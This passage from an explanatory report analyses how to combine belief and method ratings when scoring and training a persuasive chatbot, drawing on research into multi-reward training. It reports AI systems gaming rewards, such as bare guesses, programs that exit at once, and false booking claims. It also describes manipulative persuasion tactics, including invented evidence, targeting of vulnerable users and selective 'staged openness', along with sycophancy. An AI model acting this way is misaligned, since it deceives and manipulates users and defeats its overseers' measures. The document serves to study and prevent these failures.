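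Hiding the scores from developers doesn't remove the problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which whoever proposes new systems sees only whether earlier ones passed. If the required margin doesn't grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts, the proposer can eventually get a false pass with near certainty.

The simplest remedy is to apply the gate to a *lower confidence bound*, a value that the true M probably exceeds, instead of to the average. The chatbot passes only if

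average M − *t* × *s*/√*n* ≥ 0.60,

where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of parents, and *t* is about 1.66 for 100 parents and 95% confidence. The measured M must then be at least 0.65. A chatbot at 0.57 passes about 0.4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 does so falls from 97% to about 8%.

The stricter test also rejects more good chatbots. One with a true M of 0.65 fails half the time, and a chatbot needs a true M of about 0.70 to pass 95% of the time. If the clinic wants at most a 5% chance of passing any chatbot below 0.60 across all 20 attempts, it can divide the 5% by 20, which raises the required measurement to about 0.69. With more raters, the required measurement would be closer to 0.60.

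The clinic can also use one set of parents to pick a finalist and a fresh set of 100 to test it. Only one chatbot takes the second test, so the number of earlier candidates no longer inflates the error rate. This works only if the clinic accepts the result, because testing the runner-up on another group whenever the finalist fails would inflate the error rate again.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas for training. Its method chooses a model under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then tests it on held-out data and releases it only if a confidence bound satisfies the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The clinic should also allow for selecting no persuader, because a gate that always had to pick one would let a persuader through even if all of them failed.

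The guarantee covers the average, so a passing model may still treat some people badly. It also relies on harm scores from a trained model, so it can't correct for errors in those scores. Both limits apply here too. For example, a tight confidence bound on the clinic's M wouldn't help if parents never learned about the invented patient.

Pooling unrelated requirements would also be a mistake. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) studies release rules under which a model must pass a certain number out of several noisy tests. Such a rule makes sense when all the tests measure the same thing, but a separate mandatory requirement needs its own check. A clinic could therefore accept four passes out of five repeated measurements of M, but it shouldn't let good results on B, M and politeness make up for failing the check for invented patients.

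### What to publish beside the score

A single combined score does not show which ratings produced it. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this *profile aliasing* in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. For example, with three equally weighted scores, a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same total as a wrong answer in the right format.

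Other formulas also give different cases the same score, and changing the rule only changes which cases those are. The product gives (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) the same score, and a gate at 0.5 does the same for (0.7, 0.5) and (0.7, 1.0).

The clinic should therefore publish average B and average M with every combined score, along with the number of raters and a margin of error for each. Readers who disagree with the clinic's weights can then calculate their own ranking. A buyer who sees only that P3 scored 0.63 and P2 scored 0.60 would not know that P3's whole lead comes from its method, or that parents largely reject the belief it leaves them with.

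If the clinic combines ratings person by person, it should report more than averages. It should also report how many parents rated both the belief and the method highly, how many rated only one highly and how many rated neither highly, using the same cutoff for every chatbot. The mother who keeps her belief but condemns the invented story would then be counted among those who rated only one highly.

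### Whether belief change should multiply the score

A chat about the weather can get high ratings without persuading anyone, which is an argument for multiplying the combined score by the size of the belief change. A clinic trying to raise vaccination rates also has good reason to prefer a chatbot that helps many parents change their minds over one that helps few.

But multiplying by belief change lets a large change make up for a low combined score. A chatbot that moves parents by 40 points and has a combined score of 0.3 would get 12, while one that moves them by 10 points and has a combined score of 0.9 would get 9. The clinic might have chosen a strict rule for B and M so that a good result couldn't make up for a bad method, but after the multiplication, a large belief change could.

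Multiplying belief change by the combined score causes another problem when people move away from the persuader's goal. Suppose two parents each move 10 points away from vaccination, one with a combined score of 0.9 and the other with 0.2. If movement toward the clinic's goal counts as positive, they contribute −9 and −2, so the chatbot loses more points for the parent who endorses her new view and the way she reached it. Ignoring direction avoids this, but then the chatbot's score rises when people move either way, including when their answers fluctuate normally.

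A multiplier would also give a score of zero to an honest conversation that rightly leaves a parent's belief unchanged. Setting B to zero for parents whose beliefs don't change has the same drawback.

It is better to keep belief change as a separate result. The clinic can first test whether each chatbot changes beliefs more than a neutral conversation does, with enough parents to detect a difference, and then compare the B and M scores of the chatbots that pass. If the clinic needs the score to increase with persuasiveness, it can cap the credit, for example by counting any change above 20 points as 20. The chatbot that moved parents by 40 points would then score 6 instead of 12, and the one that moved them by 10 points would rank first with 9.

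## How training on two combined rewards goes wrong

The clinic could also use any of these rules to reward a chatbot in training. Since nobody appears to have trained a persuader on belief endorsement (B) and method endorsement (M) together, the evidence on combined rewards comes from language models that solve math problems, write programs or search for answers. One reward is usually for being correct, and the others are for things like being brief. Most of these experiments use rewards that a computer can check.

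Most of them train with *group-relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, and each answer gets a reward. The training software then calculates

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

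### An easy reward and a hard one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, asked whether combining two rewards can ruin training even if neither is faulty. They began with a simplified mathematical model in which each reward is either 0 or 1. For example, one reward might be for a correct answer and the other for a short one. The language model can make a quick guess, write out a worked solution, or do something that earns neither reward.

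Two numbers describe the task. The first, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The second, ρ, is the chance that a worked solution is correct when it doesn't earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

| | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Worked solution | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% |

If the training reward is the average of the two, a guess earns 0.55 and a worked solution earns 0.505. The guess wins because it always earns at least one reward, while a worked solution sometimes earns neither. In general, its lead is

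(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (score for one reward − score for neither),

which is above zero whenever η and ρ are both below 1.

Li and colleagues proved that this small lead is enough for GRPO to drive the share of guesses toward 100%, whatever mix of behaviors the model starts with. Their theorem covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, scores earning one reward above earning neither, and never lowers the score when a reward rises. The proof follows the average update and leaves out the randomness of real training.

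In the example, the model starts with 45% worked solutions, 5% guesses and 50% useless responses. Worked solutions become more common at first, because the size of each update depends on how often the model already gives that kind of response. Guesses then overtake them and reach 99% after about 10,000 updates.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants. If the designer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, a worked solution has a true value of 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.83, and a guess has 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.19. Training ends with the guess, so it reaches 0.19 when 0.83 was attainable. The true value rises before it falls, so a team that checked only the early updates would think training was working.

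If the designer values B and M equally, the guess is the better behavior, and training has found it. The theorem is therefore a warning mainly for a team that averages them for convenience but cares more about one than the other.

### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues then trained real models. One was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, which they trained on hard math problems for 500 steps. The second reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tested each version on 1,498 new problems, with four tries per problem.

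| Training reward | Solved within four tries | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal-weight sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 on correctness, 0.1 on brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Constraint that half of answers be short | 22.2% | 9 | 20.6% |
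| Gate on correctness | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Four of the rules led models to make a bare guess in about nine tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the sum answered only 1. The correct answer is 4. Extra tries barely helped such models. Qwen3-4B trained on the sum was right 20.7% of the time on a single try and 22.0% within four tries, so it must have repeated much the same guess.

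All four still beat the untrained model, whose answers averaged 497 tokens, close to the 512-token limit, and were probably often cut off. A team that had not also trained a model on correctness alone might have mistaken 22% for progress.

The gate that worked has the formula

score = correct × (1 + λ × short) / (1 + λ),

where "correct" and "short" are each 0 or 1. With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. Unlike a rule that gives B only when M is high enough, this gate gives some credit for the main reward by itself. Answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone, and the share of problems solved was 5.3 points lower. The exact λ mattered little. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, values from 0.25 to 4 left single-try accuracy between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 11.9% for the sum.

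The same thing happened in a programming test where the second reward was for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the test could do. Trained on the sum of the two rewards, Qwen3-4B mostly wrote programs that exited immediately, and it solved 10.8% of problems within four tries. It solved 58.5% when trained with the gate and 59.3% when trained on correctness alone.

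### Why the minimum failed

The theorem doesn't cover the minimum of the two rewards, which is zero for a short wrong answer. But in the simplified model, a guess and a worked solution each earn both rewards 10% of the time, so both average 0.10. The 81% of worked solutions that are correct but long score zero, so working the problem out has no advantage over guessing.

In real training, guessing probably had an early advantage. Only 0.3% of the untrained model's answers were both correct and short, so nearly all its correct solutions received no reward. A bare guess was right about a fifth of the time, so guessing was the quickest way to get any reward.

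The model trained with the gate did better even on the measure the minimum rewards, with 33.2% of its answers both correct and short, compared with 20.5% for the model trained with the minimum. It received half credit for correct long answers, which let it learn to solve problems while learning to be brief.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the product equals the minimum, so this result is evidence against using either one. The evidence is weaker for combining B and M, because they can take any value from 0 to 1 and the model would still learn something from a small improvement in the lower rating.

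### Why a small weight can lose its effect

With a weight of only 0.1 on brevity, training should still have favored correctness. In the simplified model, a worked solution scores 0.83 under this weighting and a guess scores 0.19. Training goes wrong because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. The short ones get a reward of 0.1 for brevity and the others get 0. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so each short answer has an advantage of 0.075/0.0433, or 1.73. Lowering the weight on brevity from 0.1 to 0.001 would make both the differences and the standard deviation a hundred times smaller, so the advantage would still be 1.73.

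Suppose one of the six long answers is correct and earns 0.9. Its advantage is 2.62, and each short wrong answer has an advantage of −0.13. The small weight works as intended in this group. But a model that is weak at the task produces many groups with no correct answer, and each of those groups pushes it toward shorter answers at full strength.

Li and colleagues considered the case where no answer can earn both rewards. They calculated that if worked solutions succeed at most 20% of the time, guessing takes over even when brevity has a thousandth of the weight of correctness.

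Another experiment shows how hard it is to find a safe weight. The second reward was for giving a negative number as the final answer, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward and 0.9 on the other, Qwen3-4B still solved 61.6% of problems within four tries, but Qwen3-1.7B solved only 4.0%. Every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5 on the second reward eventually made the smaller model give almost only negative answers, though this took longer with smaller weights.

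Dropping the division by the standard deviation would let the weights matter again, at least in the simplified model. Li and colleagues tested that version of GRPO only with equal weights, where it solved 21.2% of problems. They didn't test it with unequal weights, which is the more promising combination. A common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, didn't help either. With a weak penalty, Qwen3-4B was right 20.3% of the time on a single try, compared with 50.3% when trained on correctness alone. With a strong penalty, it hardly learned anything and reached 5.4%.

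A persuader could have the same problem. If eight conversations all have an M of 0.80 but differ slightly in B, the weight on B has no effect within that group, and training favors the conversation with the highest B.

### Earlier attempts to avoid a plain sum

Researchers were looking for alternatives to summing rewards well before these experiments. *Safe RLHF* used a constraint in 2023. In 2024, Moskovitz and colleagues published another constrained method, which Li and colleagues adapted for the test above. The adapted version maximizes correctness while requiring at least half of the answers to be short. The training software enforces this with a bonus for brevity, which it raises when too few answers are short and lowers when enough are.

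Once most answers were short, the bonus fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The model never recovered, probably because it was by then writing so few worked solutions that GRPO had hardly any to reinforce.

This constraint applied to the easy reward, brevity. A clinic would be more likely to set a minimum for whichever rating it trusts more. The equivalent here would be to require a certain share of correct answers and then maximize brevity. The experiments don't include that version, so the 22.2% in the table doesn't show how well constraints work in general.

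Wang and colleagues proposed another alternative in 2024, passing each reward through a log-sigmoid function before adding them. The function is steep for low values and flattens for high ones, so improving a low rating raises the score more than improving a high one by the same amount. With the settings Li and colleagues used, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.3 would add about 0.61 to the score, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 would add about 0.19.

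But their rewards were always 0 or 1. Earning either one then always adds the same amount, so the log-sigmoid method becomes an ordinary sum and fails in the same way. B and M are graded, so it is still unknown how well the method would work with them.

### A rising total and falling accuracy

Yuan and colleagues found a similar failure with three rewards, for accuracy, correct format and staying within a length limit. They trained another version of Qwen3-4B with GRPO, weighting the rewards equally. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards.

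The proposed remedy is software that changes the weights during training. It raises the weight of any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving, and lowers the weight of rewards that are already high and steady. The scores below are averages over three sets of math problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
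| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights made the model much worse at math, yet that model has the highest plain average. A team that used the same formula to train models and to choose between the finished ones would pick the model that is worst at math and see no sign of a problem. With fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as much as each other reward, accuracy rose only to 45.9, still below the untrained model's.

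Another of their experiments is closer to the two-rating case because it used only two graded rewards, one for correct content and one for citations. With equal weights, Llama-3.1-8B's citation score on a set of everyday questions rose from 38.9 to 71.7, but its correct-content score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. With changing weights, it scored 77.0 for citations and 65.3 for correct content. On a second set of questions, both scores improved even with equal weights.

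*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a failure that took longer to appear. Verma trained a small model to answer questions by searching, with a reward that added up five parts: how well the answer matched the correct one, whether the retrieved text supported the answer, how many searches the model made, whether it repeated searches, and whether its commands were valid.

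Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were being cut off and doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma then gated the other four parts. If F is the match with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, the new formula is

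reward = F + F × σ(F) × (sum of the other parts),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The factor F × σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a perfect one. If the other parts add up to 0.4, a wrong answer gets 0 instead of 0.4, and a perfect one gets 1.29. Because the gate opens gradually, it would suit ratings such as B and M better than a sudden cutoff.

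However, this formula removes penalties as well as bonuses from wrong answers. If a clinic put a penalty for invented patients behind a gate on B, the persuader would not be penalized for inventing patients when the parent rejects the belief. Verma recommends keeping safety penalties outside the gate for agents that use websites, and the same would make sense here.

The evidence that this gate helps is weaker than for the one in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. A later run without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so the gate was not what prevented collapse. A run with only the correctness reward did collapse, after the model made far too many searches, even though correctness alone gave some of the best results in the math experiments. Verma's explanation is that when one of several different rewards stops improving, the model can still learn from the others.

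The measurements are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the same finished model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma doesn't resolve the discrepancy. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy before the first collapse.

One possible fix is to normalize each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that none dominates just because it varies more. Results differ across the three sources. Li and colleagues got 21.7% in the brevity test, no better than with the plain sum. Verma tried four versions and none beat the gated reward, though one crashed and another ran out of memory. Yuan and colleagues found that a method of this kind raised average accuracy from 37.5 to 52.5 with equal weights, still below the untrained model's 55.9.

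### When combining rewards did little harm

Equal weights don't always cause a large drop in accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GRPO with PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average, accuracy fell only from 55.9 to 54.3. With a weaker starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights under GRPO raised accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9.

The choice of weights may also matter less when the rewards are strongly correlated. In an experiment on open-ended questions, a trained scoring model rated helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly rose and fell together. Training with equal weights raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and changing the weights added only 0.6. The same could be true of B and M if they are strongly correlated, though training can weaken a correlation by favoring conversations where one rating is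 high and the other is low.

The brevity reward also did less damage to some Llama models. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within the 128-token limit and kept a single-try accuracy between 55% and 62%. Training with the gate reached 62.7%, and training on correctness alone reached 76.6%. The problems were chosen to suit this model, and it could already solve more than half of them before training. Groups without a correct answer would therefore have been less common, which fits the explanation based on such groups.

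Training on a combined reward can fail late, after a short trial run would have ended. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on correctness plus the reward for negative answers. For most of the run, it kept pace with a model trained on correctness alone, but its accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the other model.

### What the gate needs

The gate in *Multi-Reward Hacking* requires one reward, called the *anchor*, to take priority. The paper's second theorem is that, in the simplified model, training with the gate leads to worked solutions from any starting mix if correctness is the anchor and worked solutions sometimes succeed.

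Li and colleagues choose the anchor without being told which reward matters most. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, measure how far each copy's answers have moved from what the original model would have written, and pick the reward that caused the least movement. Their reasoning is that shortcuts tend to be things the original model almost never does, such as answering a hard problem with a bare number. In the math experiments, the second reward moved models 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as correctness did, and correctness became the anchor every time.

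The clinic could run the same test by training one copy of its chatbot on B and another on M. But the test only works if at least one reward has no easy shortcut, and one reward will come out ahead even if both have one. B and M are both reports from people the chatbot has just influenced, whereas a computer can check a math answer against a known solution. Even if one rating is harder to fake than the other, it may not be hard enough to serve as an anchor. Li and colleagues also say that little movement doesn't guarantee a reward matches what the designer wants.

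*Safe RLHF* and the gate both assume that someone has already decided which reward comes first. Neither covers the case where several rewards deserve priority or none does, such as when a clinic wants to require both ratings equally. Choosing M as the anchor would give some credit for a well-liked method even when the parent rejects the belief, and choosing B would give some credit for an accepted belief even when the parent rejects the method.

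Verma warns that if the main reward is near zero in almost every attempt, a gate blocks the other rewards too, leaving the model with nothing to learn from. In that case, Verma suggests training on good examples first or giving partial credit.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) proposes combining policies (a model's learned behaviors) instead of rewards. It argues that weighted sums of rewards depend too much on each reward's scale and calibration, and that updates for conflicting preferences interfere with one another. The clinic could apply this by training one policy on B and another on M, but it would still have to decide how much influence each policy gets.

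All of these methods would be hard to use with real parents if the clinic trains with GRPO. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, but a parent can have her first conversation about the vaccine only once. If the clinic compared conversations with eight different parents, the scores would reflect differences between the parents as well as differences in what the chatbot did. Each math run also used at least 128,000 answers (256 or more per step for 500 steps), and the clinic could hardly debrief that many parents. It would probably have to use simulated parents or a model that predicts real parents' ratings, and the chatbot could then learn to exploit the errors in either one.

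## What a persuader would learn under each rule

Researchers have trained persuaders on mixtures of rewards other than belief endorsement (B) and method endorsement (M). In one mixture, a good strategy can make up for a poor result, much as a high M can make up for a low B when the two are averaged.

### A persuader trained on a mixed reward

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade a larger one playing a reluctant listener. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. The listener's instructions include a secret and a reason for resisting, and the persuader can't see either.

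Their method, PROBE-RPO, uses the reward

reward = outcome + strategy + λ × (sum of the per-turn rewards).

The outcome is worth +3 if the listener fully accepts the proposal, +1 if it accepts on one condition, −1 if it makes no decision and −3 if it refuses. A separate judge model scores the strategy from −2 to +2, based on whether the persuader asked about the listener's concerns, addressed them and changed its approach after pushback.

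The per-turn reward depends on three yes-or-no questions that the software asks a copy of the listener after each of the listener's replies: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The persuader gains reward when the answers move toward yes and loses reward when they move toward no. These rewards can't add up to more than 1 in any conversation, however long it lasts.

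The first two terms add up to 1 both for full acceptance with the worst strategy score (3 − 2) and for no decision with the best strategy score (−1 + 2). The per-turn reward would usually break this tie in favor of acceptance, since its weighted total averaged 0.48 in accepted conversations and 0.17 in undecided ones. In the most successful run, outcome and strategy scores tended to rise together during training, so the persuader seldom had to choose between them. B and M may conflict more often, and then it would matter how much of one makes up for a loss in the other.

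The table gives the results on 120 new scenarios.

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, not trained for the task | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Trained on outcome only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained on outcome and strategy | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
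| Trained on per-turn reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained on all three (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

PROBE-RPO mainly turned undecided conversations into acceptances, and its listeners rejected the proposal slightly more often than most others did.

The best version trained with the weight λ at 0 reached full acceptance in 35.8% of scenarios, compared with 52.5% at 0.5 and 30.0% at 1. With λ at 1, the listener's answers to the three questions ended up as favorable as with λ at 0.5, but the listener committed far less often. Asking about the listener's concerns raised the per-turn reward most. Spelling out who would do what, and when, was most closely associated with full acceptance but did worst on the per-turn reward. A team choosing λ by the acceptance rate in training would have picked 1, which did worst on new scenarios.

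Liu and colleagues warn that a persuader trained on the per-turn reward alone can keep making the listener feel better without ever asking for a decision. A cap on the total reward limits how much the persuader can earn this way, but it loses nothing by leaving the matter open. Qwen3-4B already behaved somewhat like this before training. Its listeners came to feel understood, but on average they never became open to the proposal.

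PROBE-RPO rewards effectiveness rather than endorsement, since nobody tells the listener afterwards how the persuader worked or asks whether the listener still stands by its decision. The strategy judge scores how well the persuader adapted to the listener, and a skilled manipulator can also adapt well. Liu and colleagues suggest that a listener's report of feeling pressured could count against the persuader, but they didn't ask for one, and their study had no human participants.

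Other trained persuaders have similar rewards. The reward in *PersuaRL* (2026), which trains a system to sell insurance, includes a language model's rating of persuasiveness, negotiation and engagement. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) rewards promises to donate and actual donations, and applies a penalty when the person changes their mind. That penalty is a little closer to B, because it depends on whether agreement lasts.

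### What happens when bad methods cost something

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) come closer to scoring the method in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. In their experiments, a language model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tries to convince a simulated juror to convict. The model is allowed to use only the evidence on record, which makes made-up claims easy to spot.

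Qwen3-4B was first rewarded only for the change in the juror's belief. With a stubborn juror, its average effect on the probability of conviction rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger belief shifts, but the reward could not favor them over invented claims.

With 0.3 subtracted for each kind of improper tactic the prosecutor used, the number of such tactics fell by more than half, but training increased the effect on the juror by only about 27%, compared with about 75% without the penalty. Models did better on both measures if they had first learned from another model's honest arguments.

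This reward is a weighted sum, so an improper tactic still increases it if the tactic raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The reward also penalizes each kind of tactic only once, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty.

The penalty mostly reduced coercion, such as threats or pressing the juror to change their mind. Distortion, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence, was harder to remove. If a clinic penalizes bad methods, the pressure that parents notice might likewise disappear first, while the misleading evidence remains.

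### Three ways to persuade a parent

All claims from here on about what a persuader would learn from B and M are inferences from arithmetic on invented ratings and evidence from other kinds of training.

Suppose the clinic's chatbot sometimes uses each of three approaches with parents. With *honest argument*, it states its aim and gives the evidence on both sides, which leaves many parents only moderately convinced (B = 0.60, M = 0.70). With *hidden pressure*, it hints that careful parents don't hesitate and never mentions that it has a goal. After the debrief, parents resent this but are still sure of their decision (0.95, 0.30). With *agreeable talk*, it agrees with most of what parents say and makes the vaccine sound pleasant. They enjoy the chat and drift toward vaccinating, but their questions remain unresolved, and on reflection they mostly drop the new view (0.35, 0.90).

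The last column of the table adds a fourth way, *staged openness*.

| Rule | Honest argument | Hidden pressure | Agreeable talk | Best of these three | Staged openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.52 | Hidden pressure | 0.78 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Honest argument | 0.74 |
| Weighted sum, 0.3 on B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.74 | Agreeable talk | 0.69 |
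| Product | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.32 | Honest argument | 0.53 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Honest argument | 0.62 |
| B, if M is at least 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.35 | Honest argument | 0.85 |

If the persuader can choose only from the first three options, the product, the minimum and the gate all favor honest argument. The weighted sum favors it only when the weight on B is between about 0.44 and 0.53.

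### Staged openness

Staged openness is selective evidence presented as candor. The chatbot says it wants to encourage vaccination, admits a minor drawback, such as sore arms, and cites real studies, but leaves out whatever might make this parent hesitate. Checking its stated aim and citations in a debrief reveals nothing wrong. Parents are confident in their decision and mostly accept the method, so staged openness gets a B of 0.85 and an M of 0.62.

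Staged openness beats honest argument under every rule in the table. It also wins overall under every rule except the weighted sum with 0.3 on B, where agreeable talk still scores higher. When staged openness is available, honest argument cannot win under the weighted sum, whatever the weights.

How fast staged openness would take over depends on its lead over honesty. In the simple training model used earlier, if it starts in one conversation out of 1,000 and the rest are honest, it would reach half of all conversations after about 280 rounds with the gate, 650 with the product and 3,450 with the minimum. GRPO could remove much of this difference in speed because it magnifies small leads.

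The experiments give some reason to expect this behavior. The distortions that remained despite the penalty in the Old Bailey trials are similar, and Costello and colleagues found that an AI limited to accurate arguments could still promote conspiracy theories. The chatbot could behave this way without planning to deceive anyone. The models that Wei and colleagues studied became worse during training at recognizing invented claims as false, including their own.

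A better debrief would help more than a different formula. Suppose the debrief also lists the important evidence the chatbot left out, and M falls from 0.62 to 0.40. Staged openness then scores 0.63 on the equal-weight sum, 0.34 on the product, 0.40 on the minimum and 0 with the gate. Honest argument scores highest under all four. But checking what the chatbot left out is harder than checking whether a study exists.

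### What each rule gives the persuader a reason to do

A weighted sum rewards the persuader for lowering one rating whenever this raises the other enough to increase the total. With a weight of 0.7 on B, moving from honest argument to hidden pressure gains 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 from the stronger belief and loses 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 from the worse method. With a weight of 0.3 on B, moving from honest argument to agreeable talk loses 0.075 from the weaker belief and gains 0.14 from the better-liked method.

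The two-reward theorem of Li and colleagues suggests that training adds a bias toward whichever rating is easier to earn. If parents reliably like a polite chatbot but only sometimes come to endorse a new belief, the persuader may drift toward politeness even when the weights favor belief endorsement.

With the gate on M at 0.6, honest argument passes by 0.10, and the persuader can give up that margin for a higher B. Staged openness does so well with the gate because it gives up most of the margin and still just passes, with an M of 0.62.

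In practice, ratings vary between parents, so the persuader has some reason to keep its average M above the gate by a margin. If M has a standard deviation of 0.3, only about 53% of parents would rate staged openness at 0.6 or above. If the gate is applied to each parent, staged openness has an expected score of roughly 0.45, compared with 0.38 for honest argument. Raising its average M to 0.72 would add about 0.11, though the persuader could do this either by being more honest or by appearing more honest.

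An experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a persuader might get past a gate. The researchers trained models to earn approval from simulated users. In one task, the ticket-booking tool always failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

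Under the minimum rule, the persuader gains only by raising the lower rating. For staged openness that is M, so the persuader has a reason to improve its method, or at least to make parents like it more. For honest argument the lower rating is B, so the persuader could gain by switching to a worse method that raises B. Moving from (0.60, 0.70) to (0.66, 0.66), for example, raises the score from 0.60 to 0.66. The persuader would gain from such trades until B and M were equal.

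The product is less extreme, since it gives the persuader a reason to improve both ratings. At the same starting point, an extra 0.1 of B adds 0.07 to the score and an extra 0.1 of M adds 0.06. The persuader can still raise its score by lowering one rating to increase the other by a larger percentage. Staged openness wins this way, with a B 42% higher than honest argument's and an M 11% lower.

### Meeting an average at the expense of a few parents

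Suppose the clinic instead asks for the highest average B with an average M of at least 0.60. If the chatbot uses only honest argument, the average M is 0.70. By putting hidden pressure on a quarter of parents, it can raise the average B from 0.60 to about 0.69. Those parents give the method 0.30, which lowers the average M to exactly 0.60 and so still meets the constraint.

Raising the required average shrinks this group but doesn't eliminate it. At 0.69, the chatbot could still pressure one parent in forty. It would also do better by choosing parents whose B rises most or whose M falls least, who are likely to be the trusting ones.

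Williams and colleagues found that language models can learn to target people in this way. In their therapy conversations, a small share of the simulated users approved when the model encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and encourage them, while behaving well with almost everyone else. The model was rewarded only for approval and had no average constraint to meet, but such a constraint wouldn't have prevented the behavior, because so few users barely affect an average.

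Counting only shortfalls, as Peng and colleagues propose, would remove the spare 0.10. The pressured quarter would produce an average shortfall of 0.075, and the other parents' high ratings couldn't cancel it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another recent method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The clinic could use it to require that very low values of M be no more common than with an earlier chatbot it trusts. Neither method would stop staged openness if most parents rate it just above the required level.

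### Why the persuader might stop persuading

In all of these strategies, the chatbot tries to change what a parent thinks. If its reward is based only on B and M, it is easier to tell her she is right.

Suppose a parent believes her daughter is too young for the vaccine, and the chatbot agrees. She likes the conversation and leaves somewhat surer of her belief. If B and M are both 0.90, the conversation scores 0.81 under the product and 0.90 under every other rule in the table. That is more than any of the four persuasion strategies earns under any of the rules. The debrief might not lower the score, because the chatbot used no trick she would object to.

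People seem to reward agreement. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

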